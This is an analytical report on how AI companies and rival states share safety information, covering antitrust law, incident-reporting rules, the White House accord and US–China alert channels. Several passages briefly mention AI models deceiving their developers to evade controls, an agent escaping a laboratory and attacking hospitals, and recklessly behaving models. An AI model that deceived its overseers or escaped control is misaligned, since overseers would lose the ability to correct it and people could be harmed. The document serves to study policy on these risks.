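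Some secrecy is clearly responsible, since the Forum hopes to develop and share materials that would help others working on AI safety and security but would be too sensitive to publish. Companies may also be more willing to share merely embarrassing research in private, because their lawyers and press officers have less to fear from a competitor's safety team than from the public. But secrecy would also keep the public from seeing that a company had contributed nothing.

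Companies have held back models as well as papers. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) reported that neither company would let the UK AI Security Institute test its new models, and that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. But by early December the institute had published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, so a rival would have been wrong to treat the September refusals as a permanent change of policy.

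Published safety plans leave gaps too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five companies had published fuller frameworks for managing dangerous models as American and European compliance deadlines approached. It concluded that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions. A framework without a threshold is hard to break, so publishing one commits the company to very little.

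### Cooperation or reputation?

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. A sceptic can read much of that autumn's openness as preparation for the sale. Investors, customers and regulators would prefer a company that looked responsible, and most of the public gestures required very little sacrifice. Investors who paid that price evidently didn't expect Amodei's slowdown to do the company much harm. They may have thought it would never happen, or that a coordinated slowdown would protect Anthropic's lead.

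The dates don't fit this explanation perfectly. The Forum's exchange began more than a year and a half before the listing, and the OpenAI and Anthropic tests were over a year before it. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures about two weeks after the listing was reported, when the company no longer had a sale to prepare for, though a listed company still cares about its reputation. Several incident disclosures also came when a company trying to improve its image would most have wanted to avoid them, although a company about to sell shares has strong legal reasons not to hide serious problems.

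In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) openly accepts that responsible practices can benefit a company commercially. He describes a "race to the top" in which these practices attract staff and customers until other companies copy them. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

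If Amodei is right about the race to the top, the race improves safety but makes safety practices a weaker signal of cooperative intent. Even an exploitative company will adopt a practice that attracts recruits, because it benefits from doing so. Rivals therefore learn the most about a company's intent when it shares something that brings it no recruits, customers or investors. A large workforce that cares about safety can still make a company's promises more credible. The 1,200 employees who signed the July statement could embarrass their employers by resigning, and two researchers who had left Anthropic and Google DeepMind issued public warnings within days of each other that September.

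The table compares the main episodes.

| Episode | What the sender gave up | Would an exploitative company have done it? | Could rivals check it? | Other likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum reports on jailbreaks and threats | Very little | Yes | Yes, on their own models and in their own records | Receiving other members' reports |
| Warnings about distillation | Almost nothing | Yes | Partly, by examining the suspicious accounts | Protecting sales |
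| OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 tests | Some embarrassment over models already on sale | Probably | Yes, each ran its own tests | Publicity and better testing |
| Admitting the 2026 break-ins | Reputation | Yes, if exposure was likely | Partly, through victims and outside testers | Avoiding a worse scandal |
| Anthropic's judgement that its models had behaved recklessly | More reputation | Less likely | Only with access to internal records | Supporting its case for regulation |
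| Amodei's call for a joint slowdown | Nothing until others agree | Yes, especially if it was ahead | Nothing to check yet | Keeping a lead and attracting staff |
| Planned standards body | Staff time | Yes | Not until it has rules and powers | Influence over the rules |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Nothing until others agree | Yes, as a proposal | No, they named no one to check compliance | Reputation |
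| Anthropic's pretraining figures | Knowledge of its progress, if accurate | Less likely, if accurate | No, without access to its models | Influence over the choice of measure |

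## How do antitrust and reporting laws change what sharing signals?

When Cohere's Aidan Gomez accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel", he raised a legal question as well as a commercial one. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to compete less. Two developers that tell each other what dangers remain in their next models, and when they expect to fix them, may be preventing an accident or arranging to release those models later than competition would otherwise force them to. Outsiders who know only that the companies talk can't tell which they are doing.

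American carmakers once faced this suspicion over sharing that appeared to serve the public. From the 1950s, they shared research on pollution controls and licensed the patents to one another for free. In 1969 the Justice Department sued them, alleging that they had used the arrangement to delay the controls, partly by agreeing that none would install a device before the others. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. If the department was right, the arrangement had removed their incentive to be first with a cleaner car.

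### What American law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn the most harmful kinds, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects ("per se"). They judge most exchanges of information under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Two companies that swapped jailbreaks would probably be safe under this rule, but agreeing to delay their models would be much riskier, because a court could treat the agreement as a restriction on output, like an agreement between two oil producers to pump less.

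Safety is not a reliable defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. AI developers could still argue that safer models are better products, but a court might not accept a joint delay on that basis.

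Companies also have less official guidance since late 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask either agency to review a plan, but Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that an answer often takes months. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing legal avenues nevertheless allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests. A cautious company may still hold back, since the perception that enforcers might act can be enough to deter it, as Lawfare points out.

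Private plaintiffs can also sue and recover three times their losses. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. They argued that the companies had made an illegal agreement six days earlier, when the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). They also cited the statement laboratory employees signed in July. The plaintiffs did not object to any company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for an exemption.

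The lawsuit makes it costly to endorse the slowdown, which would otherwise be cheap talk. But it doesn't help rivals tell which companies were sincere, because insincere endorsers face the same lawsuit.

### The Schiff and Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had proposed an exemption on 23 July. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers dangers such as AI that helps people make biological or cyber weapons, disrupts critical infrastructure or escapes human oversight. It also covers the theft or distillation of models by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by companies they control.

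The bill would protect companies when they exchange information and assistance about these dangers. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development or release of AI, if the companies first gave the Justice Department written notice of the danger and the planned restriction.

Several conditions are meant to prevent collusion. A company claiming the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct had any other purpose. A company receiving information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. Even if the companies proved good faith, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop them by showing that their conduct was likely to increase the dangers overall.

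The sponsors' summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), says price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets would stay illegal, but the bill states this explicitly only for information exchanges. For joint delays, it relies instead on the notice, the burden of proof and the Attorney General.

Supporters tried to pass the exemption as part of the annual defence bill. Claims Journal, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported on 15 September that it had been added to the bill. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a place for it earlier in the year. An exemption was still only a proposal in mid-November.

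### Does the law prevent sharing?

The *Just Security* article makes the fullest case for the bill. Schnabel and Crane, who wrote the article, developed an earlier version of the proposal through the Law Reform Institute, so they are advocates for it. They argue that researchers who find a flaw affecting several companies' models need to call their counterparts at once, but that company lawyers won't let them because the law is too unclear.

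Their main example is distillation. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it at all. This is consistent with the warnings three of the members were exchanging in April, which were about detection. A company could try to counter distillation by releasing a new model only to trusted customers at first. But a Chinese developer could then copy a similar model from another American company, so the restriction would work only if the companies adopted it together, and a court might hold such an agreement illegal per se.

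Schnabel and Crane give another example that doesn't involve China. An executive order asked companies to let the government review new models for 30 days before release. Several companies might be willing to allow more time, but none would want to be the only one to wait. They could solve this problem by agreeing on a longer review, but the agreement might be illegal.

They would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies but consider it insufficient, because it would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. The September lawsuit supports this point, since private plaintiffs brought it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, similarly argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing and information sharing even when they are demonstrably beneficial.

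Opponents of an antitrust exemption doubt that the law stops the companies from cooperating. OpenAI had some of the strongest reasons to say that it does, but its policy chief saw no need for a waiver, and Altman wrote that the companies need not wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law.

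The Trump administration was hostile too. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (Casper, 2026) reports that in August he had called competition among developers of language models "pretty ferocious". A regulator who thinks a market is working well has reason to be suspicious when its largest companies ask to compete less. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the same suspicion elsewhere in the administration, using "moat" to mean whatever protects a company from new competitors.

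Companies have used safety as a cover before. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model building code. They said they were concerned that burning plastic gives off toxic fumes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to what they had done.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts about an exemption and quoted them anonymously. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One cited industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another cited the engineers' case and said agencies should not trade competition against other social goals. A third wanted the government to regulate AI directly because developers had shown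 that their incentives did not lead to safety. At least one was open to an exemption, reasoning that explicit coordination without one would gradually erode competition.

The evidence that antitrust law prevents sharing comes mainly from the companies, their lawyers and their industry body, all of which would benefit from an exemption. This evidence is stronger for joint delays than for information sharing. Existing law probably allows most exchanges about jailbreaks, attacks and accidents, so guidance might be enough to reassure the lawyers. An agreement to delay models is much more likely to be illegal today, so an exemption would change more for delays than for information sharing. It would also carry more risk for delays, because agreements to delay are much more useful to companies that want to collude.

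### What an exemption would do to the signal

Legal risk discourages both trustworthy and exploitative companies from sharing. As with hazard warnings, removing that risk can strengthen or weaken the signal, depending partly on how the law removes it.

As in the earlier example, being trusted is worth 3 to a trustworthy company and 5 to an exploitative one. By sharing a certain finding, the trustworthy company loses an advantage worth 1. The exploitative company loses one worth 3.5, because it meant to use the finding against its rival. The table adds the expected cost of being sued.

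| Legal position | Legal cost: trustworthy | Legal cost: exploitative | Total cost: trustworthy | Total cost: exploitative | Who shares |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Unclear law | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 | Neither |
| Helpful guidance | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 5.25 | Trustworthy only |
| Unconditional exemption | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 | Both |
| Exemption that depends on purpose | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 5.5 | Trustworthy only |

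Guidance separates the two companies here only because the legal cost it leaves happens to fall between 1.5 and 2, a range no agency could aim for. An exemption that depends on purpose would separate them more reliably, because an exploitative company would have more to fear than a trustworthy one from a plaintiff who could obtain its internal messages and show what it was really doing.

The Schiff and Banks bill tries to create that difference by making companies prove their purpose. It would fail if courts couldn't distinguish good motives from bad ones, or if honest companies usually had mixed motives. An engineer who learns of a flaw from a rival will probably build a better product as well as a safer one. A cautious lawyer might decide the exemption did not apply, and the trustworthy company would still stay silent.

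An exemption would also make silence more informative to rivals. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said in a statement published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) that companies protected from legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". Suppose that 30% of trustworthy companies and 10% of exploitative ones share a certain kind of finding today, and that 90% and 50% would after an exemption. A rival that starts with even odds would today put the chance that a silent company is trustworthy at 44%, since its lawyers may have stopped it from sharing. After the exemption, that chance would fall to 17%. The chance that a company that shares is trustworthy would also fall, from 75% to 64%, which is just below the trust threshold.

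### What asking for an exemption reveals

A request for an antitrust exemption is, alone, poor evidence of a company's intent. A trustworthy company would ask for one so that it could cooperate without being sued, but an exploitative company with a lead would also ask, because it would like a legal way to stop its rivals from catching up.

The terms a company asks for are more informative. Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", whereas Law360 describes companies seeking a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. A company planning to collude would resist having to notify the government, prove its purpose and let outsiders read its agreements. The bill requires companies to notify the government and prove their purpose, but it also requires the Justice Department to keep the notices from the public, so competitors outside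 an agreement might never learn what it restricted.

OpenAI's position is equally ambiguous. A company that shares without a waiver accepts the risk of a lawsuit, which suggests that it values the cooperation. But a company that says it needs no waiver may not intend to share anything that would require one.

Ferguson's objection to companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption is weaker than it looks, because a company that wants every developer to slow down could sincerely support either. Asking for strict regulation is somewhat better evidence of good intent, since regulation would bind the company even when restraint didn't suit it, while an exemption would only permit restraint. The exception is when the company expects the rules to hurt smaller competitors more.

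### Reports that the law requires

Governments can also make companies share information. The table lists the main rules on reporting incidents involving the most capable models, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | What companies must report | To whom | How fast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
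| New York's RAISE Act | Similar incidents | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| The European Union's AI Act | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or disruption of critical infrastructure | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | A duty since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

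California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also requires the largest developers to send regular summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

The European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show compliance with the AI Act, sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act's duty to report still applies to it.

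A company that files a report because the law requires it reveals little about its intentions. Its rivals may not know about the report, since California exempts these reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised summaries. Ding's model of safety warnings suggests this secrecy has an advantage, because a confidential report informs officials of the danger without prompting rivals to speed up.

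Compulsory reporting helps rivals interpret what companies share voluntarily. California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. If a model breaks into another company's computers during a test but hurts no one, its developer probably doesn't have to report it unless the model also deceived the developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. So a company that tells its rivals about such a near miss is probably doing more than California requires. If a legislature widened the definition to include near misses, officials would learn more, but companies would have fewer ways to show goodwill.

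Badly designed rules could also reduce voluntary sharing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will limit what they tell one another if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. It prefers that companies share near misses voluntarily and be required to report only clearly defined harms. The risk is real, even though the Forum's members would have to file the reports and so have an interest in keeping the definition narrow.

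Penalties give companies more to lose from false or missing reports. In the earlier example, a company would admit an incident if the chance of exposure was above one in three. A fine that raised the harm from exposure from 6 to 10 would lower that threshold to one in five. California also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which makes exposure more likely. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, including voluntary statements, so a rival has slightly more reason to believe what a developer volunteers.

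The size of the fine matters. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York's maximum will be $3 million for repeat violations. The European Union can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the Californian maximum equals about 13 minutes of revenue and the European maximum about 11 days. In California, such a company would probably fear the scandal much more than the fine.

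### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence falls between a promise and a legal duty. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that it commits them to four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and board scrutiny. The article also reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

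The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

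Deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. Outsiders had struggled to tell what would break Anthropic's old commitment to pause, but from 1 January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord "nonbinding", so a company would not break the law by missing a deadline.

A company that doesn't comply might be punished in other ways. Earlier in 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models for 18 days, so the companies knew that it could hurt them without a new law. That threat gives even an exploitative company a reason to comply, but it is less predictable than a fine, because an administration can punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety or overlook a missed deadline by a company it favours.

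All six companies signed, so the signatures don't help rivals tell them apart. Hiring an auditor won't reveal much either, since all six have agreed to do it. As with the embedded evaluators, rivals will learn more from the terms of access and from whether a company chooses an auditor with a record of publishing criticism.

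## Can rival states use AI safety information to reassure each other?

The White House has ways to punish an American company that breaks its accord, but nobody has comparable power over the United States or China. If the two governments agreed to share test results and one misused them, no court would order it to pay damages to the other. The injured side could only withhold its own information or leave the agreement, as happened when New START broke down.

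Governments also keep secrets as a matter of policy. An engineer who reveals that a company is hiding a dangerous model may have legal protection, whereas an official who tells a foreign government that their own state is hiding one may go to prison. Both well-meaning and hostile governments will stay silent about much of what their AI can do, so a rival can infer less from a state's silence than from a company's.

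Each government also doubts that the other's companies are independent. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. American law lets intelligence agencies compel communications companies to hand over foreigners' messages. Suppose an American official thinks there is an 80% chance that a Chinese developer means to keep an agreement and, separately, a 70% chance that Beijing would let it. The chance that the developer will keep the agreement is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. This is below the two-thirds trust threshold in the earlier example, even though the official trusts the developer itself.

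### Locks for a rival's bombs

The closest precedent is American help with nuclear safety and security. A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s and wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, a senior Pentagon lawyer described the locks in a public speech.

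The United States was later less willing to share. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, fearing that helping would reveal too much about the design of American warheads. After 2001, the United States gave Pakistan training and equipment to protect its weapons, but not the locks. But American and Russian weapons scientists worked together closely on nuclear security during the 1990s.

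The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared these decisions in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) and attributed them to how much sensitive knowledge the helper would have to share. The early locks were simple, so the Americans could convey the basic idea without revealing how a warhead worked. Later locks were part of the warhead's internal design, and explaining one properly would have taken long contact between engineers to pass on skills that are hard to write down. Governments allow that kind of contact only if their scientists have already built up some trust.

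American and Russian scientists already had experience working together from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Chinese and American weapons scientists had much less shared experience when China made its request.

Politics could explain some of the same decisions. In the 1990s Russia was poor and fairly friendly, and Washington feared that its nuclear material would be stolen. Relations with China were worse after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The Soviet case favours Ding's explanation, since the United States shared the idea with its main enemy at one of the most dangerous points of the Cold War. But there are too few cases to tell how much each factor mattered.

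Locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear launches made both the United States and the Soviet Union safer, but sharing the idea revealed little about American intentions. An aggressive United States would also have wanted to prevent an unauthorised Soviet launch, so it would have shared the idea just as readily. A suspicious Soviet general could therefore accept the advice and still expect an attack.

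American help with China's civilian nuclear power came with conditions. According to AFSA, the association of American diplomats, the United States began helping China build a nuclear safety regulator almost from scratch in 1981. By the late 1980s, Chinese specialists were spending months or years training in the United States. To meet American conditions for nuclear trade, Chinese leaders committed in principle to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States gave its help partly in exchange for that commitment, so China had reason to welcome it whatever it thought of American motives.

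### Which AI safety work exposes least

Rival governments can cooperate on some AI safety work, such as agreeing on what counts as an AI incident, without revealing how their companies train models. Other safety work is riskier to share because a method for controlling a model may also make it more capable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models both better behaved and more useful.

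*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four kinds of safety work against four risks: cooperation might advance AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm. The table shows the ratings.

| Area of work | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
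|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as shared incident definitions | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification, such as checking how much computing power a developer used | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations of what models can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

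Bucknall and colleagues judged that protocols and verification are easier areas for cooperation. Protocols mostly contain what both sides already know. Verification confirms a claim that the developer has already made, so the inspector doesn't need to discover anything else. They compared verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

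Verification still has risks. Inspectors in a data centre might learn how its security works, and a country that helped design the checking equipment could hide a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Evaluations are harder to share because testers use special techniques to get a model's best performance, and a rival could use them to improve its own model. A hostile developer could also train its model to do well on a test for a dangerous ability. Tests of biological or hacking skills may also draw on secret expertise.

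These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and they date from April 2025, a year before Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview. Sharing a method for eliciting that model's hacking skill now looks riskier than "minimal to moderate", although sharing a test for false or biased answers remains fairly harmless.

### What an exploiter would refuse to share

The safety information that is safest to share is usually the least reassuring to a rival. For example, a state that planned to exploit its rival would lose nothing by agreeing on what counts as an AI incident, so the rival can learn little about the state's plans from that agreement.

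Verification research is more promising because it makes a stronger signal possible later. Joining a project on measuring computing power is weak evidence of cooperative intent, since an exploitative state might happily join too. A state would give stronger evidence by letting its rival install the resulting equipment in its data centres, where it could expose secret training runs. An exploitative state would lose a great deal by agreeing to this, while a trustworthy state would lose less, provided the equipment revealed nothing else.

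A government could also warn its rival about flaws that its AI models had found in the rival's power grid or telephone network. Intelligence agencies value such flaws as ways into foreign systems, so an exploitative government would lose much more by sending the warning than a trustworthy one would. Both countries' agencies would probably object strongly.

### What Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026

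The United States and China had limited official contact on AI before 2026. Their officials held a dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Either president could state that principle without revealing anything about his country's nuclear command system.

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the Trump administration discussed a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called it "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead. Bessent thought Beijing wanted to talk because the United States was ahead. If he was right, China's willingness to talk was weak evidence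 of goodwill, since a country that is behind has reason to seek limits whatever it plans to do later.

By early September the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, quoted Bessent as wanting more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". The two sides kept American chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

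China accepted within days. During Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

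The Chinese and US governments described their AI talks differently. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the September meeting as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Including AI in trade consultations gives the talks a regular place on the calendar, but a tariff dispute could interrupt them. When asked whether a dialogue with Washington was enough to govern AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

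In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). Without a threshold for sending alerts, neither side can easily accuse the other of failing to send one.

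### What an alert would reveal

A government has a selfish reason to report some incidents. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory's control and breaks into American hospitals. If Beijing stays silent, there is a 10% chance that Washington mistakes the accident for an attack and retaliates, which would do China 20 units of harm. An alert cuts that chance to 2%, reducing the expected harm by 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 units. Even if the alert does China 1 unit of harm by revealing what the agent can do, Beijing will send it whether its intentions are good or bad.

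If the agent instead damages only Chinese computers, Washington has nothing to retaliate for, so sending an alert gains China nothing and still lowers its payoff by 1. A government that reported such an accident anyway would give its rival a useful warning to its own disadvantage, which would be better evidence that it wanted to cooperate. The channel may well prevent a war even if neither government ever sends an alert of this kind.

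A hostile government could also abuse the channel by passing off an attack as an accident. Suppose half of all serious intrusions by AI agents are accidents, and that governments send alerts after 90% of accidents and 30% of deliberate attacks. An alert then raises the chance that an intrusion was an accident from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%, but nobody would want to rely on the alert alone. The sender could make it more believable by attaching the agent's records or helping the victim shut the agent down.

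### Taking information while offering to exchange it

Twelve days before Bessent met He, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The Next Web reported the accusation in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Chinese officials had already responded in talks that July by defending distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The technique is common and isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

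A dispute of this kind makes later offers less convincing because it lowers the trust that each side starts with. In the first example, the 80-to-20 act of sharing was convincing enough when the initial chance of trustworthiness was 50%. If the accusation has reduced that chance to 30%, the same act raises it only to 63%, just short of the two-thirds threshold.

If a safety exchange would give China a closer look at American methods, a Chinese offer to hold one would be weaker evidence of goodwill, because a government seeking to exploit the exchange would be more eager to propose it. American companies have a similar worry, and three of them have been warning one another about distillation.

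Chinese officials have their own grounds for suspicion. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials publicly recommended the talks as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. If Americans ask how a Chinese laboratory secures its models, they could therefore be asking about safety, looking for evidence of distillation, or spying. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had sought the talks because it feared that China was gaining an advantage, and they predicted further American controls.

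These suspicions are less of a problem for incident alerts than for joint testing, because a short message that an agent has escaped, listing the addresses it is attacking, gives the recipient no access to the model. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, found that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity despite the accusations of theft.

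### Institutes, scientists and the Manchester Compact

Governments and researchers also exchange AI safety information in larger groups. The table compares what each channel asks of its participants.

| Channel | What participants contribute | Cost to a participant | Would an exploitative state join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI institutes | Testing methods and joint tests | Some expertise, and sometimes access to models | Yes, to learn from the others |
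| International AI Safety Report | Experts' time and published research | Almost none | Yes |
| Unofficial dialogues between scientists | Opinions and proposals | Little for the state, more for an outspoken scientist | Yes |
| US–China incident channel | Alerts | Embarrassment and some knowledge of its models | Yes, for incidents that cross borders |
| Manchester Compact, as proposed | Disclosure of risks and incidents | Depends on the terms | Yes, if it stays a statement of principles |

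The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in November 2024. Its members tried out a joint test of AI models, using software that Britain and Singapore developed. The American and British institutes went further that year and tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release. China wasn't among the network's ten founding members, so the governments sharing the most sensitive material were mainly allies, which needed the least reassurance.

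China took part in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its interim edition of May 2024 involved 30 countries, including the United States, as well as the European Union and the United Nations. Because the report reviews mostly public research, a government gives up hardly anything by nominating an expert. The report can help rivals agree on which dangers are real, which may matter later when one of them sends a warning. Bucknall and colleagues caution that governments might try to influence such reviews to suit national interests.

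Scientists can sometimes talk when officials can't. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Western and Chinese researchers have issued joint statements, and at their 2024 meeting in Venice they identified verification as an area for cooperation. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear threats, describes an unofficial dialogue on nuclear security between Chinese and American experts that continued while official channels were down. Participants in such meetings can't commit their governments. But Ding's Russian case suggests that the contacts may become valuable years later, when governments want to share something complicated and need people on the other side whom their own scientists trust.

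Joint papers create similar contacts. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, though most American papers in the field had no foreign co-authors. The American and Chinese governments may not have intended this cooperation, so it is poor evidence of what either wants.

On 30 November 2026, Britain proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham plans to seek the compact in 2027 through Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

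Britain has given up little so far by making the proposal. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Passing a law first would have been a costlier signal, since it would have bound companies operating in Britain whatever other countries did. Britain also gives up less by calling for disclosure than the United States or China would, because it relies mostly on foreign companies for its most capable models.

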